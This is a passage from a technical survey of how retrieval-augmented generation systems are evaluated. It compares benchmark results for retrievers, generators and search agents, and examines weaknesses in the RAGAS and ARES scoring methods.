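| Embedding model | Hit@10 | Hit@10 with reranker | Hit@4 with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-02 | 0.6506 | 0.7467 | 0.6625 |
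| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.6718 | 0.7183 | 0.6364 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.6381 | 0.7059 | 0.6169 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.3556 | 0.4176 | 0.3716 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.1479 | 0.1909 | 0.1639 |

The best Hit@10 was 0.7467 and the worst, without a reranker, was 0.1479. Systems built on any of these models would get the same score on a generation-only test.

Even at the best figure, 0.7467, a retriever would often miss some of the evidence, and a question with one missing passage may be unanswerable. If the retriever found each piece of evidence with that probability, independently of the others, it would find everything for 56% of the two-piece questions, 42% of the three-piece ones and 31% of the four-piece ones, or about 47% of all answerable questions. The true share is probably higher, because the passages for easier questions tend to be found together, but it can't be higher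 than about 75%.

### Separating retriever loss from generator loss

Tang and Yang next tested six generators, first with the top six chunks from the best retriever and then with the gold evidence. These are two of the three conditions in the earlier comparison, so the difference in scores again estimates how much is lost to imperfect retrieval, and the errors that remain with gold evidence can be attributed mainly to the generator.

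| Generator | Accuracy, retrieved passages | Accuracy, gold evidence | Difference | Still wrong with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PaLM | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ChatGPT | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Improving the retriever first made sense for a developer using GPT-4, which answered most questions correctly once it had the right evidence. ChatGPT would have reached only 57% even with a perfect retriever, close to the 55% it scored on RGB's questions about combining documents, so a better generator would have helped it more.

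However, the two accuracy columns cover different sets of questions. The scores on retrieved passages include the 301 unanswerable questions, while the scores on gold evidence exclude them because they have none. GPT-4's accuracy on the answerable questions with retrieved passages was about 50% if it refused all 301 correctly, and about 63% if it refused none. Using retrieved passages instead of gold evidence therefore lowered its accuracy by 26 to 39 points. The loss was probably near the top of that range, because Tang and Yang found that GPT-4 handled unanswerable questions fairly well. The same calculation gives a loss of 7 to 20 points for ChatGPT.

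The loss also includes errors caused by irrelevant text. Retrieved chunks contain such text and the gold evidence doesn't, so a generator that had all the evidence it needed but answered wrongly because of the noise would add to the loss attributed to the retriever. RGB's noise test could help separate this effect from that of missing evidence, which is a reason to use both designs.

The generators' ranking also changed. Claude 2.1 came second on retrieved passages and fourth on gold evidence, so a generation-only test would have ranked it well behind PaLM. The unanswerable questions could explain this if Claude refused most of them and PaLM answered most.

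### How far the criticism of RGB and RECALL holds

Tang and Yang were right that neither dataset scores retrieval, even though the RGB team used a retriever to gather its passages.

Tang and Yang also wrote that both datasets mainly cover simple cases that need a single piece of evidence, and that neither tests reasoning over complex questions with several pieces. This is fair to RECALL, which supplies one passage per question, but 200 of RGB's questions, a fifth of the dataset, need facts from more than one document. Tang and Yang list "integrative" questions among the conditions that the two datasets cover. RGB's integrative questions are simpler than MultiHop-RAG's questions, since they join two facts and MultiHop-RAG's need up to four, but many of MultiHop-RAG's comparison questions also set separate facts side by side.

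MultiHop-RAG has its own weaknesses, some of which Tang and Yang acknowledge. They limited answers to a word or a name so that they could score them by simple accuracy, and they capped the evidence at four pieces. Short answers are easier to guess. Comparison and temporal questions make up 64% of the answerable ones, and most have two possible answers. A model that guessed on all of these and got every inference question wrong would score about 32%, which is what Llama 2 70B scored with gold evidence.

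GPT-4 also wrote and checked the questions, and it was one of the six generators tested on them. A question that GPT-4 tends to misinterpret was less likely to pass the check, so the dataset may favour GPT-4 over the other five.

The number of pieces of evidence can overstate how much reasoning a question needs. Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) object in *GRADE* that such datasets count a "hop", or reasoning step, for every retrieved chunk, even when the facts don't build on one another. One of MultiHop-RAG's inference questions asks which platform is at the centre of three articles, about the policing of AI voice cloning, a debate over "reaction" videos, and the app that young people use most overnight. A system that found only the article on reaction videos could probably give the correct answer, YouTube, although Hit@K would count two thirds of the evidence as missed.

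### When the model runs the search

In Tang and Yang's experiments, the retriever ran once, on the question as written. An agent writes its own queries, so the passages it gets depend on the model as well as the retriever. Testing an agent on documents chosen by the testers therefore doesn't measure how well the model writes queries.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RGB, measured how large that part is. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and that has three authors, one an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, and confirming it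 takes the article itself and two staff profiles.

Researchers usually test agents on such questions with live web search. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that this can't isolate the retriever's effect, because web pages change, search companies don't disclose how they rank results, and benchmark answers leak onto the web. Their benchmark, *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

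OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The collection also includes Google results for about seven simpler questions made by splitting each original question, added to make the search difficult.

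Each agent could search any number of times and saw the first 512 tokens of five documents per search. The team compared BM25, a long-established word-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. "Evidence found" is the share of evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point. The search counts are for the embedding model.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, embeddings | Searches |
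|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 61.70% | 78.98% | 21.74 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 56.64% | 73.24% | 23.97 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67% | 42.89% | 35.50% | 52.63% | 18.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 22.96% | 50.84% | 10.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 16.42% | 36.89% | 8.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 3.12% | 7.80% | 0.94 |

These models are from 2025, and current ones would do better, but the comparisons between columns still matter. The better retriever added 14 points to GPT-5's accuracy and 21 to GPT-4.1's. With the better retriever, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 35 points. Most of that gain came from better searching, since GPT-5 found more than twice as much of the evidence with the same retriever. Little of it came from better reading, because GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence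 documents.

Generation-only scoring would have missed nearly all of this. As an agent, Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average and scored 10.36%. Given the evidence documents, it scored 83.25%, only ten points behind GPT-4.1, so generation-only scoring would have made it look like a reasonable cheap substitute.

Final-answer accuracy can also hide differences in how well models search. With the embedding retriever, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 scored within a point of each other, but Claude found 51% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 only 37%. Claude's developers would gain more by improving how it uses the documents, and GPT-4.1's by improving how it searches.

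A retriever's score from a single search on the question is also a poor guide to how well an agent will do with that retriever. When Chen, Ma and colleagues used each full question as the query, BM25 placed 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results and the embedding model placed 14.5%. But GPT-5 found 61.70% of the evidence with BM25 by writing its own queries, 23 per question.

The fixed collection is artificial because every document in it was included for one of the questions. To check whether this mattered, the team added 9.7 million unrelated web documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the embedding model and rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25. The embedding model kept a much smaller lead, but the team ran this check only on its two weakest agents. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its two scores on the fixed collection. That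 comparison changes both the retriever and the documents, so their effects can't be separated.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in November 2026, along with variants that address this weakness. *CORE* (2026), which presents a search method for research agents, uses all 830 questions. It also uses 232 further questions over about six million Wikipedia articles, and a version that pairs the original questions with a web collection of 400 billion tokens that was built independently of them.

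Some agents search without a conventional retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent explores the BrowseComp-Plus collection with terminal commands and no index. Such an agent may never receive a ranked list, in which case MRR and MAP can't be computed, but a tester could still count how many evidence documents it opened.

### Finding the step that failed

Tang and colleagues reported in November 2026 that researchers still judge agentic systems mainly by their final answers, which don't show how often a system searched, when it stopped or which searches it needed. Unnecessary searches can slow a system down, and in the Adaptive-RAG tests they cite, forcing several rounds on questions that needed only one search also lowered the F1 score by 3.7 points.

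*SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, proposes a measure of the search process called progress rate:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\text{number of successful reasoning steps}}{\text{total reasoning steps}}$$

An agent that takes eight steps, four of them successful, and reaches the right answer has a progress rate of 0.5, while one that takes a single successful step and then guesses has a rate of 1. Progress rate should therefore be reported with a final-answer score. Someone also has to decide which steps count as successful.

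*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds multi-step test questions from simpler ones. It starts with a simple question, such as what type of church Amherst, in the Australian state of Victoria, had by 1857 (Wesleyan). It then finds a document about the answer, generates another question from it (which theological perspective is that church associated with?), and merges the two. The merged question asks for the theological perspective associated with the type of church established in Amherst by 1857, and the answer is Arminianism. A tester who has the intermediate questions can see that an agent answering "Wesleyan" has completed only the first step.

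The 1,305 questions have two to four steps, which either form a chain like this one or gather separate facts for a comparison. The team kept a question only if a model could answer it with all the documents, but not from memory or with any one document removed. Three people then reviewed every question. The filtering model was GPT-4o-mini by default, so stronger agents may know some answers that it didn't.

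An LLM judge accepted 88.1% of GPT-5's answers on two-step comparisons. On four-step chains, the headline result of 22.6% is the exact-match score (19 of 84 questions). The judge accepted 33 answers (39.3%), so strict matching accounts for part of the apparent failure.

You and colleagues also counted the steps that agents took. On the four-step chains, GPT-5 averaged 4.48 steps when it was right and 8.25 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.17 when right and only 2.76 when wrong. When they failed, GPT-5 tended to keep searching and DeepSeek-R1 stopped too soon, so a cap on the number of searches might save money with GPT-5 but wouldn't help DeepSeek-R1. The step counts don't prove that long searches cause wrong answers, because an agent that can't find a document will keep looking.

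*When Failures Propagate* (2026) investigates what causes failures by planting a fault at a chosen step and observing the effects. For example, a tester could make the first search on the Amherst question return a passage that names the wrong church. If the final answer changes, the tester knows which step was responsible, whereas someone reading the record of an ordinary failed search can only suspect a step.

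*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for retrieval, synthesis, tool use and resource management. It has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about networks of scientific papers that cite one another, and every agent gets the same seven tools and the same limits on tokens, turns and tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet was better at putting the evidence together.

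### Generating multi-step tests from new documents

A company can't use these benchmarks to test retrieval from its own files, and writing questions by hand is slow. Brehme and Jatowt's tool, TRIAD, generates questions from the database that the company's RAG system already searches. It picks a document, retrieves similar ones, looks for a topic that connects them, and has a language model write a question. Another model rejects questions that a single passage could answer.

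Brehme and Jatowt tested TRIAD on the documents behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two established sets of multi-step questions, to compare its questions with the originals. They checked 200 of TRIAD's questions by hand. At least 90% were answerable, and 91% of those from HotpotQA's documents and 85% of those from MuSiQue's needed more than one passage.

However, the generated questions were much easier for a retriever. This table gives the share of relevant passages in the top five, which Tang and Yang call Hit@5.

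| Embedding model | HotpotQA, generated | HotpotQA, original | MuSiQue, generated | MuSiQue, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.247 | 0.105 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.910 | 0.194 | 0.931 | 0.541 |
| Google Embedding-001 | 0.950 | 0.206 | 0.946 | 0.629 |
| Google Embedding-002 | 0.940 | 0.198 | 0.967 | 0.772 |

Brehme and Jatowt suggest that similarity search easily finds the documents behind TRIAD's questions because TRIAD builds each question from documents that another similarity search had already grouped together. They find it reassuring that generated and original questions show similar trends, and the four models do rank in the same order on both, but the size of the gaps can change. Google's Embedding-002 beat bge-small by 23 points on MuSiQue's original questions but by less than 4 on the generated ones. On HotpotQA, the best three models were within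 4 points of one another on both sets. A company could use TRIAD to rule out a very poor retriever, but in a case like MuSiQue's it might wrongly conclude that the other three were about equally good. It might also conclude from a score of 0.91 that retrieval was no longer a problem.

TRIAD's unanswerable questions also seem easy. Three small models recognised 94% to 99% of them, whereas the best of 13 models refused only 42.7% of the unanswerable company queries that Miao and colleagues collected.

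GRADE, the generator by Lee, Kwon and Jin, controls difficulty directly. They turned news articles from July 2024 to April 2025 into a graph of facts, followed paths of two to five links, and wrote questions whose answer lies at the end of the path. They then rated how hard the evidence for each question is to retrieve:

$$D_r(q) = 1 - \min_{c \,\in\, C_q} s(q, c)$$

Here $C_q$ is the set of passages needed to answer question $q$, and $s$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the question and a passage. The formula uses the lowest similarity because one missing passage breaks the chain. *MHTS* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier generator, from largely the same team, that subtracted the average similarity from the number of hops. An average can hide one passage that is very hard to find. Also, since the similarities rarely differ by as much as 1, the number of hops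 almost entirely determined the rating.

Sorting the questions by hops and retrieval difficulty gives a grid of 16 cells, each with its own error rate. On health news, OpenAI's o1-mini got 22.4% of the questions wrong in the easiest cell and 63.6% in the hardest. On sports news, the figures were 24.1% and 57.1%. If errors rise mainly with retrieval difficulty, the retriever needs work, and if they rise mainly with the number of hops, the generator probably does. The two causes can't be fully separated, because a question with more hops also needs more passages, which gives the retriever more chances to miss one.

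GRADE's hop counts are open to the same objection that its designers raised against MultiHop-RAG. One of GRADE's two-hop questions asks what condition the actor Matthew Perry experienced because of elevated ketamine levels in his blood. The first hop is that Perry had elevated ketamine levels, and the second is that such levels led to respiratory depression, which is the answer. Because the question already states the first fact, a system that retrieved only the passage about ketamine and respiratory depression could answer correctly. The check by You and colleagues, which removes one document at a time, should reject questions like this.

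## Scoring without reference answers: faithfulness and relevance in RAGAS

RAGAS scores a system's answers to whatever questions people ask, so it needs no prepared test set. Es and colleagues designed it for developers of RAG systems, who usually have no reference answers or human labels but must still choose a retriever, a model and a prompt.

The usual alternatives did not suit such developers. Perplexity on a sample text doesn't always predict how well a system will perform, and some commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it. Question-answering datasets mostly contain short answers copied from a passage, which may not resemble the system's real work. RAGAS instead estimates what Es and colleagues call "proxies for correctness", along with the usefulness of the retrieved passages.

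### The three formulas on one example

One question in WikiEval asks who directed the film *Oppenheimer* and who stars as J. Robert Oppenheimer. The context has three sentences: the first names Christopher Nolan as the director, the second describes the plot and the source book, and the third names Cillian Murphy as the star. Suppose a system answers, "Christopher Nolan directed the film, and Tom Cruise stars as J. Robert Oppenheimer."

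To score faithfulness, an LLM judge (GPT-3.5 in the original experiments) breaks the answer into short statements. A second prompt gives the judge the context and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no for each. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the subset that the judge finds supported, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

The context supports the statement about Nolan and not the one about Cruise, so $F = 1/2$.

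Every statement has the same weight, so an answer with nine harmless supported statements and one wrong drug dose scores 0.9. The score also depends on how the judge splits the answer into statements. The *Faithfulness* page of the current Ragas documentation uses the example answer that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, while the passage describes him as German-born and gives the date as 14 March. Splitting the answer into a place and a date gives 0.5, but a judge that kept it whole would give 0.

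Answer relevance works backwards from the answer. The judge receives only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it could be answering. An embedding model converts these and the real question $q$ into vectors, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

Suppose the judge writes three questions from the answer about Nolan and Cruise, with similarities of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90 (invented figures). The answer relevance is then their mean, 0.93. If the answer had covered only Nolan, the judge would probably have written questions like "Who directed *Oppenheimer*?", and similarities of 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 would give 0.85. An incomplete answer therefore scores lower, as Es and colleagues intended. By design, the score doesn't measure truth, so naming Cruise instead of Murphy doesn't lower it.

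A perfect answer rarely scores 1 because the judge's questions seldom match the user's wording. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the complete answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917 for the question "When was the first super bowl?" Scores are easier to interpret when comparing two systems on the same questions than as grades out of 1.

For context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question:

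$$CR = \frac{\text{number of extracted sentences}}{\text{total number of sentences in the context}}$$

In the *Oppenheimer* example, the judge should extract two of the three sentences, which gives a score of 0.67. Es and colleagues wanted to penalise unnecessary text because long contexts cost more and models often overlook information in the middle of them.

The formula requires a count of sentences, which is easy to get wrong. The plot sentence contains the names "Martin J. Sherwin" and "J. Robert Oppenheimer", so software that split the text at every full stop would count five sentences and lower the score to 0.40.

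Repetition causes a similar problem. Another WikiEval question asks when the Chimnabai Clock Tower was completed and whom it was named after. The context that Es and colleagues present as highly relevant has two sentences, and only one contains the answer, so a strict judge would score it 0.50. The less relevant version has eight sentences, not counting a stray heading, and gives both facts twice. It scores 0.125 if the judge extracts only the sentence with both facts, and 0.375 if the judge also extracts the two that repeat them. Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of the three qualities to score, since ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences in longer contexts.

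Chunk size changes the score too. If one sentence holds the answer, a chunk of four sentences scores 0.25 and a chunk of sixteen scores 0.06, though a generator could answer from either. A developer who tuned a system on this score would tend to choose small chunks, but in the CRUD-RAG experiments larger chunks gave better answers to questions about several articles.

### A false answer with high scores

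Suppose a system reads only the altered Champions League passage and answers, "FC Barcelona won the 2017–18 UEFA Champions League." Faithfulness is 1, and answer relevance should be close to its maximum, because the judge will probably generate the user's question from the answer. The altered passage should also have the same context relevance as the original, because the judge would extract the same sentences from both.

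If the system had instead correctly answered that Real Madrid won, faithfulness would be 0 and the other two scores would hardly change, so RAGAS would rate the false answer above the true one.

Answer relevance depends more on an answer's wording than on its truth. If the system answered only "FC Barcelona", the judge could still score faithfulness, because the prompt that splits the answer includes the question. But the published prompt for answer relevance includes the answer without the question. Given only the club's name, the judge might write a question about Barcelona's stadium, which would lower the score. "Real Madrid CF" would lose points in the same way.

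A better judge could not fix this while following the same definitions, because they use only the question, the passage and the answer. If Barcelona really had won that final, those three texts would be the same, and so would any score computed from them, but the answer would be true.

If the retrieved passages are true, whatever follows from them is also true, so an answer that is fully faithful to them and addresses the whole question is correct. How well a faithfulness score indicates correctness therefore depends on the collection, and it is a better indicator for an assistant that searches a carefully maintained manual than for one that searches the web.

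*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) argues that generic RAG evaluation assumes the evidence is complete and correct, while the passages retrieved for a support case may mix old and current policies or omit a critical step. An answer can be relevant to the question but still not fit the customer's case, for example because it ignores what the customer has already tried.

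*Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a system that drafts environmental enforcement reports, and notes that a report can still count as faithful when it cites a wrongly retrieved condition. The project uses RAGAS scores but adds a check on plant scope, presumably to confirm that the cited material concerns the right plant. It also has an LLM judge grade the reports against a rubric, because none of the RAGAS scores measures whether a report makes a coherent legal argument or admits the limits of its evidence.

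If the retriever returns both the original and the altered Champions League passages, the definition of faithfulness doesn't settle whether the claim that Barcelona won is faithful, because one passage supports it and the other contradicts it. Under the RAGAS prompt, the judge decides only whether the context supports each statement, so it could reasonably answer yes for both Barcelona and Real Madrid.

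### Half of the evidence

RGB's two-part question is who won the Super Bowl's most valuable player award in 2022 and in 2023. Suppose one retriever returns a single sentence saying that Patrick Mahomes won in 2023. The judge extracts it, and context relevance is 1/1, or 1.0. A second retriever returns ten sentences, including one about Mahomes and one about Cooper Kupp, the 2022 winner. Its context relevance is 2/10, or 0.2, although only this context contains both answers. The formula measures the proportion of retrieved sentences that are useful, so a context can score high even when it is missing part of the answer.

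As a partial safeguard, the published prompt tells the judge to return "Insufficient Information" if it finds no relevant sentences or concludes that the context cannot answer the question. A judge that applied this rule to the single sentence about Mahomes would extract nothing, and the score would be 0. The same context can therefore score 1 or 0, depending on whether the judge extracts any helpful sentence or requires a complete answer. If it scored 0, a context with half of the evidence would get the same score as one about a different sport.

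Answer relevance and faithfulness can give hints. If the system answers only for 2023, answer relevance should fall, because the judge's questions will not mention 2022. If the system adds Kupp from memory, answer relevance rises again, but faithfulness drops to 1/2. An invented name for 2022 would produce the same scores, so a developer would know that the context was missing something but not whether the answer was right.

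The developer also couldn't tell whether the retriever was at fault. The collection may contain a passage about Kupp that the retriever missed, or it may contain none. RAGAS works from the retrieved passages, so its scores are the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires gold evidence or someone who knows what the collection contains.

A fixed output format can sometimes do part of that job. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) applies rules and patterns to the raw output of a system that extracts sustainability figures into a table, and scores how complete the data are. That stage uses no language model or human labels. This works because the developer knows in advance what sort of entries the table should contain, which is a weak form of reference that isn't available for a user's open question.

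### A correct refusal

When every retrieved passage covers the 2022 Super Bowl and the question is about the 2023 one, a system passes in RGB only if it replies that its documents don't contain the answer.

The faithfulness of a refusal is hard to define. A reply such as "I don't know" contains no claim about the world, so the judge may extract no statements, and the formula becomes 0/0. If the judge does extract a statement, such as "the documents do not name the winner", it must decide whether the documents support a claim about what they leave out.

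Under the published formula, the answer relevance of a refusal depends on its wording. The judge can reconstruct the user's question almost exactly from "The documents don't say who won the 2023 award", so that refusal should score well. "I don't know" contains nothing about the question and should score badly. WikiEval's example of an answer with low relevance begins by claiming that the launch date and time of an Indian space mission "have not been provided", yet a judge could easily turn that sentence back into the original question about when the launch was due.

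The library's code handles refusals differently from the published formula. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of RAG for legal research, found that the code also classifies each answer as committal or non-committal, and sets the relevance score to 0 for non-committal answers, meaning evasive, vague or ambiguous ones such as "I don't know".

In NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the same logic, the judge generates three questions by default and flags each one separately. The score becomes 0 only if the judge flags all of them. A hedged answer could therefore score about 0.9 in one run and 0 in the next if a single flag changed.

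This rule can dominate the average. Suppose two systems each receive the same 100 questions, 20 of which their documents cannot answer, and every committal answer scores 0.9. A system that makes up answers to those 20 averages 0.90, and one that correctly refuses to answer them averages 0.72. *All for law and law for all* reports a similar effect on contract questions. When the researchers removed the multiplier, a basic prompt and a hand-tuned one both scored around 0.9. They concluded that the average mainly reflects how often a system gives non-committal answers.

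Of the three metrics, only context relevance gives a sensible score in this case. The judge should return "Insufficient Information", and the resulting 0 is correct because the context cannot answer the question. But a developer who looked only at the averages would think the system was doing badly on all three.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, uses RAGAS's faithfulness judge, but first a separate judge, which is over 97% accurate, checks whether each response is an "I don't know". The final score then depends on whether the documents contained an answer to the question.

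| Question | The system answers, at least in part | The system says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, fully or in part | The ordinary metric score | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

This scoring rewards correct refusals and penalises both answering unanswerable questions and refusing answerable ones. It requires each question to be labelled as answerable or unanswerable, so it is no longer fully reference-free. A developer without labels could treat a question as unanswerable when its context relevance is 0, but then the judge's mistakes about the context would also affect which refusals counted as correct.

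### A true answer from memory

A model that reads only a noise passage about the 2017–18 season's top scorer may still answer "Real Madrid won" from memory. That answer scores 0 for faithfulness, the same as the false answer "Liverpool won". Counting statements the passage doesn't support as false would overestimate how often the system was wrong.

Faithfulness and correctness can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a system. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests a method that steers a model away from misleading context and towards its own knowledge. It measures factual accuracy under one prompt, and compliance under another that asks the model to adhere strictly to the context. A method that discounted the retrieved text would raise the first score and lower the second. A developer who measured only faithfulness would see the drop but not the gain in accuracy, even if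 users wanted the model to correct errors in its documents.

A high score doesn't show that the model used the passage either, because the judge only compares two texts.

The judge model also relies on knowledge from its training. In the Super Bowl example for faithfulness, the answer scores 1.0 even though the retrieved passage never uses the words "Super Bowl". The passage describes the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" of January 1967, and the judge needs outside knowledge to match the two names. Most readers would accept this step, but the same reliance on outside knowledge could lead a judge to mark a true claim as supported when the passage says nothing about it. The faithfulness score would then miss answers that the generator produced from memory.

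Users decide how strict the judge should be. Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* shows how to rewrite the faithfulness prompt. In its example, a passage describes machine learning as using algorithms to learn from data, and the claim that machine learning uses statistical techniques gets a verdict of 0 because the passage doesn't mention them. A judge held to that standard might reject the Super Bowl answer, so two teams that both report a faithfulness of 0.9 may have judged claims by different standards.

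### The library in 2026

Ragas, as the library spells its name, has expanded beyond RAG pipelines. Its *Migration from v0.1 to v0.2* describes the start of this move to language model applications in general. By November 2026 the current release was 0.4.3, and version 0.4 had reorganised the library around experiments, in which a developer runs several metrics on each version of a system and tracks the results.

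The formulas for faithfulness and answer relevance are unchanged. For faithfulness, users can now replace the judge's yes-or-no step with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier trained to detect unsupported text. Answer relevance is now called both "answer relevancy" and "response relevancy".

Context relevance has changed the most. The library's index still listed it in May 2024, but Ragas' *List of available metrics* for version 0.2.7 omits it. The library later restored it with a new calculation, described in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*. Two differently worded prompts each ask a judge to rate the whole context as 0 (not relevant), 1 (partially relevant) or 2 (completely relevant). The library divides each rating by 2 and averages the results. The stated reasons for the change are efficiency and fewer errors in identifying where sentences begin and end.

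The new version handles the Super Bowl question better. A judge would probably rate the lone sentence about Mahomes as partially relevant (0.5) and the ten sentences with both winners as completely relevant (1.0). The old formula ranked them the other way round, at 1.0 and 0.2. But the new scale has no obvious penalty for the eight unnecessary sentences, which the metric was originally meant to penalise. The metric has kept its name but now measures something closer to sufficiency, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. The migration guide for version 0.4 still summarises it as the percentage of retrieved context that is relevant.

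Most of the additions compare something with a reference. These are the main metrics for RAG in the current documentation.

| Metric | What the judge compares | Reference answer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer with the context | No |
| Response groundedness | The whole answer with the context, rated 0 to 2 | No |
| Answer relevancy | Questions generated from the answer with the real question | No |
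| Context relevance | The context with the question, rated 0 to 2 | No |
| Context utilization | Each passage with the system's own answer | No |
| Context precision | Each passage with the reference answer | Yes |
| Context recall | Claims in the reference answer with the context | Yes |
| Factual correctness | Claims in the answer with claims in the reference answer | Yes |
| Noise sensitivity | Claims in the answer with the reference answer and the context | Yes |

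Context recall and factual correctness fill the two gaps in the original design. According to Ragas' *Context Recall*, measuring recall "always requires a reference" because it depends on what the retriever missed. The judge splits the reference answer into claims and calculates the share that the context supports. For the Super Bowl question, the reference has one claim about Kupp and one about Mahomes, so the context that mentions only Mahomes scores 1/2.

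However, the page's own example suggests that a judge may not follow the metric's definition. The question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the reference answer is Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The passage doesn't mention the tower, so the score should be 0 by definition, but the reported score is 1.0. The judge probably supplied the missing fact itself.

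Factual correctness compares the claims in the answer with those in the reference answer and reports precision, recall or F1, which combines the two. In the example in Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the reference also gives its height, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. The claim that Barcelona won would score 0 against a reference that names Real Madrid, so this metric detects the error that the original three metrics miss.

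An older metric, answer correctness, is more lenient. According to Ragas' *Metrics*, which documents version 0.3, it weights factual overlap at 0.75 and embedding similarity at 0.25. Two sentences that differ only in the name of the club have very similar embeddings. If their similarity were 0.9, the false answer would still score 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, from similarity alone.

Context precision exists in two versions that can give opposite results. Ragas' *Context Precision* defines it as a rank-weighted score, in which $v_k$ is 1 if the passage at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 if not:

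$$\text{Context Precision@}K = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Precision@}k \times v_k}{\text{number of relevant passages in the top } K}$$

Suppose the retriever returns the altered Champions League passage and then the original, and the system answers "FC Barcelona". With "Real Madrid CF" as the reference, only the second passage is relevant, and the score is 0.5. Context utilization, the reference-free version, judges the passages against the system's own answer. Only the altered passage then counts as relevant, and because it ranks first, the score rises to 1.0 even though that passage misled the model.

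Neither version penalises evidence the retriever missed, because the denominator counts only the relevant passages it retrieved. For the earlier question about the profit margins of Google, Apple and Nvidia, with gold passages at ranks 2, 5 and 14, average precision over the top ten was 0.30. Context precision divides the same sum by two instead of three and gives 0.45.

Reference answers can cause problems too, because they seldom list every true statement. Noise sensitivity measures how often a system makes incorrect claims when it draws on retrieved passages, so lower is better. In an example from Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, an answer about the Life Insurance Corporation of India makes three claims, including that the company contributes to the country's financial stability. A retrieved passage supports this claim, but the reference answer doesn't mention it, so the metric counts it as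 incorrect and the score is 1/3. The same answer would score 3/3 on faithfulness.

Writing reference answers also takes the labour that Es and colleagues wanted to spare developers. A language model could write them from the company's own documents, and Ragas' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations* advertises automatic creation of test datasets. But if the model worked from the altered Champions League passage, its reference answer would be "FC Barcelona", and the false answer would also score 1 on factual correctness.

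## Trained judges corrected by human labels: ARES

ARES trains small judges on the user's own passages, then uses a few hundred human labels to measure the judges' errors, correct the scores and give each score a confidence interval. RAGAS sends the same prompts to a general-purpose judge whatever the documents are about, and gives no estimate of how often that judge is wrong.

### How ARES trains its judges

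The language model FLAN-T5 XXL writes a question about a passage and then the answer, using the user's example questions and answers as a guide. ARES searches the collection with each question and keeps it only if the top result is the passage it came from. This filter removes vague questions such as "Who won the tournament?", for which the search could return a report of almost any final. It also removes good questions that the search model handles badly, so the judges train mostly on questions whose evidence is easy to find.

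Each question that passes the filter becomes a positive example, together with its passage and answer. ARES makes negative examples by swapping in a wrong passage or a wrong answer. Half are "weak" negatives, which are usually obvious, and half are "strong" negatives, which are harder to spot.

| Judge | Weak negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | A random passage from elsewhere in the collection | Another passage from the same article, such as one about the top scorer |
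| Faithfulness and answer relevance | An answer written for another passage, such as "Patrick Mahomes" | An answer that FLAN-T5 writes to contradict the passage, such as "FC Barcelona" |

If a document has only one passage, ARES picks the strong context negative from the ten passages that BM25, the word-matching method, ranks as most similar. Some strong negatives are probably mislabeled. For example, an article about a season may name the winner in several places, and ARES would label a second passage that names the winner irrelevant because the question didn't come from it.

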